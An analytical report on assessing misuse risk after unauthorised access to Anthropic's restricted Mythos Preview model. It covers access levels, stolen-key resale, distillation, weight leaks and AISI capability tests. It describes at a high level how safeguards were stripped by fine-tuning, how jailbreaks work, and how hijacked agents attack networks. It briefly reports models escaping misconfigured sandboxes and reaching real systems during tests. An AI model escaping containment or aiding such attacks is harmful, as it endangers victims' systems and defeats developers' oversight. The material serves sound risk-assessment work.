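# Assessing how far misuse could go after unauthorised access to a powerful AI model

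## Restricted models and the Mythos access case of April 2026

A restricted model is an AI model that its developer offers only to chosen users because of what others might do with it. Unauthorised access means using or possessing such a model without the developer's permission, whether or not harm follows. When it happens, the developer and the authorities have to judge how far misuse could go, often before anyone has found a malicious act. Ordinary computer security only partly helps, because investigators of a normal breach ask which files the intruder copied or which machines they damaged. Someone who spends two weeks with a powerful model may copy and damage nothing but still obtain a working method for breaking into other people's systems.

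The problem became public in April 2026, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group of outsiders was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public.

### Why a developer restricts a model

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its skill with vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an outsider do things the owner never allowed. Bloomberg quoted the company as saying that the model can find and exploit them "in every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user tells it to. A software maker can use the model to find and repair flaws in its own product, but a criminal can use it to exploit those flaws before they are repaired.

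Anthropic tried to give software makers a head start through Project Glasswing, a selective-access programme it announced with the model. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company named twelve launch partners, including itself, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. About 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The partners were meant to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them, according to an AFP story published by Khaleej Times as *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026). By late May the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which cites the trade outlet CyberScoop.

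A restriction of this kind limits the number of organisations with access, but doesn't directly limit the number of people. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people probably had access across the first 40 or so companies, and he thought a leak was nearly inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Besides these partners, Anthropic works with a small number of outside vendors who help it develop its models, and the reported unauthorised access came through one of them.

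An outsider's capacity for misuse after gaining access depends heavily on whether they can obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. An outsider who can only send prompts to a model on someone else's servers has weaker access, because the developer or the host can cut it off.

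How far misuse could go also depends on the model's safeguards, which limit harmful use by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Filters and monitoring are separate from the model itself, and a developer can turn them off to measure what the model does without them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes". This matters in the April case because the contractor involved evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). It is unclear from press accounts which safeguards, if any, were running in the contractor's environment.

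### The case by date

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. A handful of people in a private Discord channel, whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, say they gained access to Mythos Preview the same day (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, 2026). According to Bloomberg, the group used one member's access as a worker at an Anthropic contractor and an informed guess about the model's online location.

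The public first heard of it two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its report on the evening of 21 April. The report relied on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Bloomberg wrote that this source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model.

Anthropic said the same day that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through one of its third-party vendor environments, the computer systems that its outside contractors use. SiliconANGLE reported on 22 April that the company also said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

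Anthropic confirmed less than many of the headlines reported. It said it was investigating and named the kind of place where the access would have happened, but it did not confirm that the access had happened. Its reassurance was about how far the outsiders got into other systems, and it said nothing about what they asked the model to do.

Anthropic had not said when the access took place or whether anyone had removed data, according to Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*. In late April, the trade outlet VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. On 27 May, *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026) still described the investigation as open. Anthropic appears to have published no outcome since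 then. Press coverage up to late October 2026 reports no findings, and the company's latest traceable statement dates from 21–22 April.

### Who vouches for which fact

Nearly everything the public knows about the group's conduct comes from the group. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* cites Bloomberg's report that the group performed harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and the source's claim that it could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez cited Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. The table sorts these points by who vouches for them.

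| Point | Who stands behind it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation is under way into claimed access through a vendor's environment | Anthropic confirms it | The company's statement of 21 April |
| No sign of activity beyond the vendor or of effects on Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic says so | Its own inquiry, then at an early stage |
| Outsiders had working access to the model | Bloomberg reports it | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
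| Access began on 7 April, and regular use followed | The group claims it | The source's account to Bloomberg |
| The group did harmless tasks and no cybersecurity work | The group claims it | The source's account to Bloomberg |
| The group could reach other unreleased models | The group claims it | The source's account to Bloomberg |
| Access continued when the story appeared | Bloomberg reports it | The source's account; the demonstration supports it up to the day it took place |

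A live demonstration is good evidence only that the person giving it could use the model at that moment. Screenshots may show earlier use, but the source chose which ones to show. Neither can rule out that the group also used the model in other ways.

The claim of harmless use matters most for an assessment, but it is among the weakest. The source told Bloomberg that the group was "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", a line that Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* repeats with some sarcasm. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group kept to simple tasks so that Anthropic would not notice it and shut it out, and SiliconANGLE also reports that the group avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. People who only wanted to play with a new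 model would have reason to be this careful, but so would people who planned to do harm later, and the record does not show which kind of people these were.

Later events involving Anthropic are easy to confuse with the April case, but none of them resolves it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers had used prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from a model of that class. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same technique. Semafor could not say what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks. That affair concerned a way around the safeguards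 of a model already on public release. The incidents that Anthropic discussed in August involved Claude models that had got into real computer systems during security tests. In October the company confirmed a break-in through third-party business software. It said that the intruder had reached sales, personnel and IT systems but not the model weights, as Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reported.

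### Severity and likelihood

Commentators drew opposite lessons from the April story within two days. *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, argued that either Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims and the lapse is colossal, or the lapse is minor and Anthropic has been exaggerating the danger.

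The dilemma is a fair criticism of Anthropic's security, but as a guide to how bad the incident was, it conflates severity with likelihood. Severity is how large a harm would be if it occurred, and likelihood is how probable the harm is. A model could be capable of helping someone cause great damage and still, in this case, have been obtained by people who used it to build websites. The severity would then be high and the likelihood of harm from this group low. Anthropic would not have exaggerated the model's danger, but it would still be to blame for the security failure.

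Multiplying the probability of damage by its size gives an expected loss, but that figure can hide the difference between a smaller, more likely loss and a much larger, less likely one. For example, a hypothetical one-in-ten chance of $10 million in damage and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion in damage both have an expected loss of $1 million. A company could pay for the first after it happened, but the second might call for warning hospitals and banks at once, even though it probably won't happen.

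Any estimate of the likelihood of misuse also has to cover people other than the group that came forward. Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence services had not got in too, and Lindner went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that China already had. He offered no direct evidence, but reasoned that a state can reach whatever a hobbyists' forum can. That is a fair reason to raise the estimate, particularly if, as the security executive Ram Varadarajan told SiliconANGLE, the access "didn't require a sophisticated attack". But the route depended partly on one insider, and its use by one group does not prove that another group used it. Bloomberg left open whether anyone else was using Mythos without permission, and for what purpose.

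Resolving disagreement about severity requires tests of the model, because evidence about the Discord group can't show how dangerous the model is. AFP noted accusations that Anthropic had overhyped its product, and Lindner himself was unsure how much of the supposed danger was real and how much was marketing.

### Incident or hazard

Severity and likelihood both concern harm that has not happened, or that nobody has found. One widely used vocabulary distinguishes this from harm already done. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an online monitor that sorts news stories about AI into incidents and hazards. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system has led to actual harm. An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system's development or use could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm.

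The monitor's entry on this case, OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI*, classifies the event as a "hazard" because no direct harm has occurred but misuse could plausibly lead to severe harm, such as disruption of critical infrastructure and economic damage. According to the entry, the development and use of an AI system with advanced cybersecurity abilities are central to the event. The entry treats Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, and the involvement of large companies and governments, as a sign that the risk is credible.

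The entry carries notices that the text is machine-generated and does not represent the official views of the OECD. Its conclusion still looks right on the known facts. The argument that the danger is credible is weaker than the rest because it relies on the developer's own behaviour. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it judged the model dangerous, so citing the restriction as evidence of danger mostly repeats the company's judgement and will not persuade someone who suspects hype.

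The label is also provisional and coarse. It rests on the absence of reported harm, so a single confirmed attack that used the model would turn the hazard into an incident, even if the attack predated the entry. The label doesn't distinguish degrees of severity, so an hour of supervised prompting and the theft of a full set of weights could both count as hazards. In this entry, the "Severity" field only repeats the category, "AI hazard".

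### What an assessor has to find out

To get from that label to a judgement about how far misuse could go, an assessor needs answers to four questions.

- **What access did the outsiders have?** Sending prompts through a contractor's environment is much less than holding the weights, and an afternoon is less than two weeks. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic has confirmed neither the kind of access nor its dates.
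- **What can the model do?** The answer has to come from tests of the model as the outsiders could use it, with whatever safeguards were on or off, and with the skill and computing effort they could bring to it.
- **What uplift did it give them?** Uplift is how much a model raises a given person's chance of success over the other tools that person has. An expert with good tools of their own may gain little from a model that would transform what a beginner can attempt.
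- **What evidence of use is there?** Here the source's assurance about simple websites needs checking against logs, and a search that finds nothing is worth only as much as its chance of finding misuse had there been any.

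## What kind of access was gained, and for how long

Journalists wrote in April that outsiders had "access" to Mythos Preview. That could mean anything from typing questions into a chat window to having a copy of the model, so an assessor has to be more exact. The table sets out four levels of access, which differ in what the intruder can do, what the developer can still see and whether the developer can revoke the access.

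| Access level | What the intruder can do | What the developer can still see | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with safeguards on | Get the answers that the safeguards let through | Prompts and answers, if someone keeps logs | Yes |
| Prompting with safeguards off or reduced | Get nearly anything the model can produce | The same, or less if monitoring is off too | Yes |
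| Retraining on the developer's servers | Change how the model behaves, including what it refuses | The training examples and later prompts | Yes, by deleting the altered version |
| Holding the weights | Run, retrain and copy the model | Nothing | No |

At both prompting levels, the model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The operator can log requests and can end access by closing an account or cancelling a key, the string of characters that identifies a customer's software. The log may do little to identify an intruder, because requests made with a customer's key look like the customer's own. Some hosts don't keep prompts by default, so they can't review what an intruder asked.

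An intruder gets far more out of a model when its safeguards are off. Nobody has said publicly which version the group in the April case reached. The two prompting levels are also less distinct than they appear in the table, because users sometimes get past refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse.

Retraining, which developers usually call fine-tuning, means training a finished model further on examples that the user chooses. Some developers sell this as a service that lets customers upload examples and then prompt the altered model, but never gives them its weights. In 2023, Qi and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. An intruder at this level may therefore be able to remove the refusals that protected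 the model at the level below.

Someone who holds the weights can do all of this without the developer's knowledge. Hardware limits them, since the largest models need many expensive chips to run at a useful speed. That would stop most hobbyists, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group that can rent or buy the machines.

A higher level of access isn't always more dangerous. Someone who heavily prompts a very capable model for two weeks with its safeguards off could do more harm than someone with a full copy of a mediocre one.

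### What limits an intruder who can only send prompts

The evidence Bloomberg described shows people sending prompts to Mythos Preview, and no published account suggests that they could retrain it or copy its weights. What such a group can do with a model depends on the account's usage limits, the tools connected to the model, how long the access lasts and how many people share it.

Developers measure usage in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each a little shorter than an average English word. Nobody has published the limits on the contractor's account, so suppose that it allowed 1 million tokens a day. Over the 14 days from 7 to 21 April the group could have used

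1 million × 14 = 14 million tokens.

For comparison, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a budget of 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network. The invented account would have covered 14% of that budget.

The group might still succeed at a network attack with 14 million tokens, because the 100 million tokens were an upper limit and a successful attempt may have needed fewer. Across its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same absolute amount. Going from 14 million to 100 million takes nearly three doublings, so the group's chance of success in a single attempt would be lower than AISI measured by almost three times that amount. The gain per doubling differs from task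 to task, so the size of this reduction does too.

Smaller tasks fit the token budget better. AISI also tested the model on exercises that each involve a single hacking skill, allowing up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the easier ones and up to 50 million on the harder ones. Fourteen million tokens would cover five full runs of an easier exercise but only about a quarter of a full run of a harder one. An assessor who learns that an intruder had a small quota should therefore check which tasks it was too small for.

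The token total is directly proportional to the inputs. If the access had lasted until 27 May, when the press still described Anthropic's investigation as open, the users would have had 50 million tokens over 50 days. If the limit applied to each user separately, eight users would have had 112 million tokens in the original fortnight. To use all of them in one long attack, they would have had to carry the work from one account to the next. Otherwise they would have had eight shorter attempts.

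The usage limit can matter much more than the length of the window, because a working day on an account with no effective limit can allow far more use of the model than two weeks on a capped one. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes how someone with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. Even at $100 per million tokens, an invented price set deliberately high, $1 million buys 10 billion tokens, a hundred times AISI's budget for one attempt.

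Tools matter because they let a model run programs and act on a network itself, rather than relying on a person to carry out its suggestions. AISI, for example, gave Mythos Preview network access and told it to attack. A contractor's environment might offer no such tools, but an intruder can often supply their own, since software that sends prompts can usually also send descriptions of programs for the model to call. The security company Symantec ran a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service, and one request from attackers included around 74 tool definitions, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. Supplying tools would be harder for an intruder who could use only a chat page.

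### Fixing the two ends of the exposure window

The exposure window runs from the first unauthorised use until someone cuts off access. If the group's account is accurate, the 14 days in the example are a minimum, because it reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Without good logs, an assessor may know only when a way in first existed and have to guess how long it took someone to find it. For systems open to the whole internet, the safe guess is almost no time. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a network of decoy systems called MadPot. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that the median time between switching on a new decoy and the first attack aimed at AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and that the fastest attack took 87 seconds.

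Those figures count attempts on systems that anyone could reach, so they have little bearing on the Mythos case. But in other cases, they weaken the common reassurance that a publicly exposed system was open for only a day.

### How access spreads to other people

Access spreads most simply through sharing, as apparently happened in the Discord group. To the developer, a shared account can look like a single busy user, so the number of accounts is only a lower limit on the number of people using the model. Someone without the login can also ask a member to run a prompt and pass back the answer, and no record would show that they were involved.

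Selling access is a larger business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident responders at Mandiant, describes a trade in other people's paid access to AI models (the name combines "LLM", for large language model, with "hijacking"). Help Net Security reports that some groups break into companies, while others collect the stolen access and resell it to subscribers. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google's researchers infer from the gap that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys.

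Resale makes it harder to say when an exposure window has closed. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Its subscribers lose access only briefly before the service moves them to another victim's account. A company that cancels its stolen key stops its own losses, but the person who was using the key may be sending prompts through another account the same evening.

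Attackers can also use stolen access to steal more. CJ Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that the company's MadPot system had captured requests from criminals' AI agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing computer security, and their requests included working notes from the campaigns. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* quotes Amazon's description of the largest campaign as "a self-sustaining operation". The agents stole keys to AI models, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool, which supplied the computing for further thefts. Amazon linked the activity to China-based or China-aligned groups with moderate confidence.

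The agents' notes listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that not all of them had necessarily been breached. The notes are better evidence of how the operators organised their work than of how many keys they took. A usage limit on each key does little to limit total use when operators have a pool of keys, because they can switch to another key when they reach the limit on one.

Symantec's decoy study, published in October 2026, suggests what some buyers and thieves want the access for. The operators sent the decoy their complete working instructions because they believed a live model would carry them out. According to Help Net Security, the instructions told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. Using a stranger's model saved the operators money, hid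 their identity and let them avoid a provider's account bans.

The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the study. Most were searches for usable models or exposed settings, or attempts to use stolen keys, so the number is a much better measure of interest in free access than of attacks. The decoy had no real model behind it, so the study also cannot show how well the plan would have worked. It does show that whoever runs the hijacked service can read every instruction, while the company that trained the model sees nothing if the service runs on the victim's own machines.

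All of these cases involve models that ordinary customers can buy or download. Trading access to a restricted model would be harder because few organisations hold keys, the developer knows which ones they are, and an advertisement would alert it. But scarcity raises the price a buyer would pay. For the April case, private sharing looks more likely than open resale, and it is harder to detect.

### Copying a model through its outputs

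Cutting off access doesn't recover what the model has already written. A list of software flaws stays useful until the makers fix them, and people can share a working attack program without having access to the model themselves. After a short incident with a small quota, these saved outputs are probably the main way harm could continue once access ends, because a single valuable answer can be very short.

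Someone who collects a large set of questions and the model's replies can also train a second model to give similar replies, which developers call distillation. The second model is not a copy of the original's weights, and it will tend to be good only at the kinds of task that the questions covered. But the person who trained it controls it, the original's developer can't withdraw it, and it doesn't come with the original's filters and monitoring.

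An early example is Alpaca, a model that researchers at Stanford University built in March 2023. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then retrained a small model from Meta on them for less than $100. Fourteen million tokens over 52,000 examples is about 270 tokens each, enough for a short instruction and answer, so the invented Mythos account could have supported a project the size of Alpaca. That would be enough to teach a model to follow instructions in a certain style, but it is much less clear that short answers could teach it to plan a long attack. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for a single attempt at such an attack.

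Commercial copying is far larger in scale. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and of using the answers to improve their own models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and one network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

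These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind them, but the scale is still useful for comparison. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, more than 1,100 times the budget in the Mythos example. A handful of people on one capped account could not copy a model on anything near that scale. An assessor should take distillation much more seriously where the account had no cap, or where the users asked only about one narrow and dangerous subject.

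### Why a leak of weights cannot be undone

The best-known leak of model weights happened to Meta in 2023. On 24 February, the company announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already shared the files through a network with no central server to shut down. Within days of the leak, a programmer had released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

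Once LLaMA's weights were circulating, Meta had no account to close and no log to check. It couldn't count the copies or see what people did with them, and any safeguard it added later would have protected only the versions it still controlled. A leak of this kind therefore exposes the model indefinitely. If an outsider had instead obtained an approved researcher's login to a LLaMA service on Meta's own servers, Meta could have ended the access by cancelling the login.

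The LLaMA leak is a poor guide to how much harm a leak would do today. LLaMA was a weak model by the standards of 2026, and in July 2023 Meta itself released a successor for anyone to download. Mythos Preview is also likely to need much more hardware than a laptop, which would slow its spread. But hardware gets cheaper and programmers find ways to shrink models, so a leaked copy would become easier to run over time.

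### The public record on weight theft

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported no confirmed cases of weight theft as of December 2025. The LLaMA leak is consistent with that finding because it did not require breaking into Meta. The company had given the weights to outsiders, one of whom apparently passed them on.

Several break-ins at AI companies have become public since then. In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on the site. Anyone can download those models, so the greater worry was that someone might alter them. Anthropic says its October break-in did not reach the model weights.

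The closest case to weight theft is a pair of breaches at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research machines, and the next day they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run unauthorised work there. Fireworks presented both breaches as part of the wider wave of LLMjacking.

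Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. It later acknowledged an "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. "Secrets" here means passwords, keys and similar credentials. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's 9 November bulletin, says the exposed material included unfinished model weights. It also says Fireworks had no evidence of a leak of prompts or answers, which its main services do not keep by default.

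Accounts differ on which breach exposed the models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, links the partly built models to the first breach and tens of thousands of files to the second. But Inc. Russia lists model weights in its account of the second. The word "impact" is also too vague to show whether the intruders copied the files or only opened them.

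Whether anyone has stolen model weights is harder to answer than it was in December 2025, because Fireworks has acknowledged that intruders reached some. These belonged to unfinished models in a small number of customer accounts. The models were probably adaptations of public ones, since Fireworks mainly works with models whose weights are already public. This could be a serious commercial loss for the customers, but it would give an intruder little ability to do harm beyond what a free download of a public model offers.

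No confirmed theft of a leading restricted model's finished weights appears to have become public by early December 2026. This doesn't rule out a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice. A company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet unless the law requires it to report the theft, and a government that had taken the weights would have strong reasons to hide it.

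The credentials taken at Fireworks may have led to more damage than the models. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had given Fireworks an access key. According to Inc. Russia, an attacker obtained that key, found more credentials in the material it exposed and used them to publish a malicious add-on. Fireworks detected the intrusion into its own machines on 24 October, and 杨 reports that Fireworks saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. Cursor did not block the last of the attacker's activity until 1 November, about a week later. An assessor who took the end date from Fireworks alone would have missed that later activity.

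Fireworks also said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, then acknowledged a month later that intruders had reached some of them. This is a reason to treat Anthropic's early reassurance in the April case as provisional.

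## What the model has been shown able to do

The harm someone could do with a given level of access depends on the model's abilities, and most evidence of those abilities comes from capability tests. Testers give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how often it succeeds. Assessors can use these results without relying on the intruder's honesty.

Each test covers one version of a model, with one set of tools, on one target. The intruder may have had a different version, worse tools, a harder target or more patience than the testers.

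### Why a test can mislead in either direction

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and computing power to get a model to perform at its best. When elicitation is weak, the model fails at tasks it could otherwise do, and an assessor who relies on the result will underestimate what an intruder who tries harder could do with the model.

The software around a model can make a large difference to what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company's report on its own tests of the model, includes an example with the older Claude Opus 4.6, which was given a piece of code to speed up. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its task and connects it to tools, Opus 4.6 made the code run 190 times faster. With an experimental scaffold, it made the code run 427 times faster. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had reached 252 times with the standard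 scaffold, so a tester who used only that scaffold would have concluded that the newer model was worse at the task.

What a model can do also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results on six hacking exercises that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over the years, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

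Other features of a test can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in an intruder's hands. Practice targets are often simpler than real ones, with nobody defending them. The testers are usually experts, who know which tools to connect and can recognise a useful answer. A beginner with the same access might get much less out of the model.

There is some evidence that users of Mythos Preview need little expertise. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) by morning. But these were professional engineers at the company that built the model, and the anecdote omits how many of their colleagues tried the same thing and failed.

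### AISI's simulated network attack

The best independent evidence on Mythos Preview comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to carry it out.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the test's design in more detail. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones so that testers can see how far a failed attempt got. In the original version, the model used a simple scaffold with standard security-testing tools.

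In results that AISI published in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The averages matter for misuse because a skilled person working with the model could take over where it got stuck. AISI tested the model alone, so the results may understate what the two could do together.

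Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second practice network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. AISI reported in May that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

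It matters which checkpoint the outsiders used in April. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats the stronger one as the version that Project Glasswing partners received on 7 April. AISI doesn't specify the partners' version in its own account. If Epoch AI is right and the contractor had the same version, the better-known figure of 3 in 10 understates the capability of the model the Discord group was using. But a contractor that evaluates models might have had an earlier version.

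### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 30%, but the true rate, over a very large number of attempts, could be quite different. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. AISI would see three or more successes in ten only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 7%, and three or fewer equally rarely if it were 65%.

The table applies the same calculation to AISI's other results on The Last Ones.

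| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April results | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap a great deal. If both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate of about 45%, a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the increase from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself.

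An attacker who can try repeatedly cares less about the rate per attempt than about the chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. At the two ends of the interval, 7% and 65%, that chance is 30% and over 99%. So even a fairly low success rate could be enough for a persistent attacker.

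The formula assumes that a failure doesn't affect the next attempt. That holds on a practice network, which testers can reset. A real company may notice the first attempt and close the weakness that the second would have used. Some failures will also repeat, because a model that can't get past an obstacle once is likely to get stuck there every time. The assumption is more plausible for an attacker who tries many different companies and needs only one to be vulnerable.

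Repeated attempts also use more tokens. Five attempts at AISI's full budget would use up to 500 million tokens, about 36 times the 14 million available to the hypothetical account.

More attempts by AISI would narrow the interval. For example, 30 successes in 100 attempts would put the true rate between about 21% and 40%. But a more exact success rate for the same practice network wouldn't help an assessor judge how the model would do against a company with a security team.

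### From a practice network to a real one

AISI says its test networks have no active defenders and lack defensive tools that companies often have, and that the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover how an attacker would get in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone has gained access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

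Another result suggests that good maintenance helps contain the model. According to the Anthropic card, outside testers found the model very capable of escaping from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running untrusted programs, when the sandbox had known weaknesses or mistakes in its settings. The model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

These limits should affect which victims an assessor worries about. AISI's practice company is very different from a large bank with staff watching its network around the clock, but it might be quite similar to a small clinic with old software and one part-time technician. An attack on such a clinic could still hurt people.

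However, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects that it would do better with more tokens. A criminal group with a large supply of stolen access could therefore get further than the model did in the test, at least against targets that nobody is monitoring.

### Anthropic's claims about software flaws

Anthropic's own claims go further than AISI's results because they concern real software. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The oldest flaw they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mythos Preview was also much better at writing exploits than Opus 4.6, which had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview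 produced 181 working exploits.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic offered two substitutes.

Professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that if this rate holds for the rest, the model has found over a thousand other critical flaws. But Anthropic paid the reviewers, and its procedure sends them the most severe findings first, so the 198 are probably not a random sample. The rate could be lower among the unreviewed reports.

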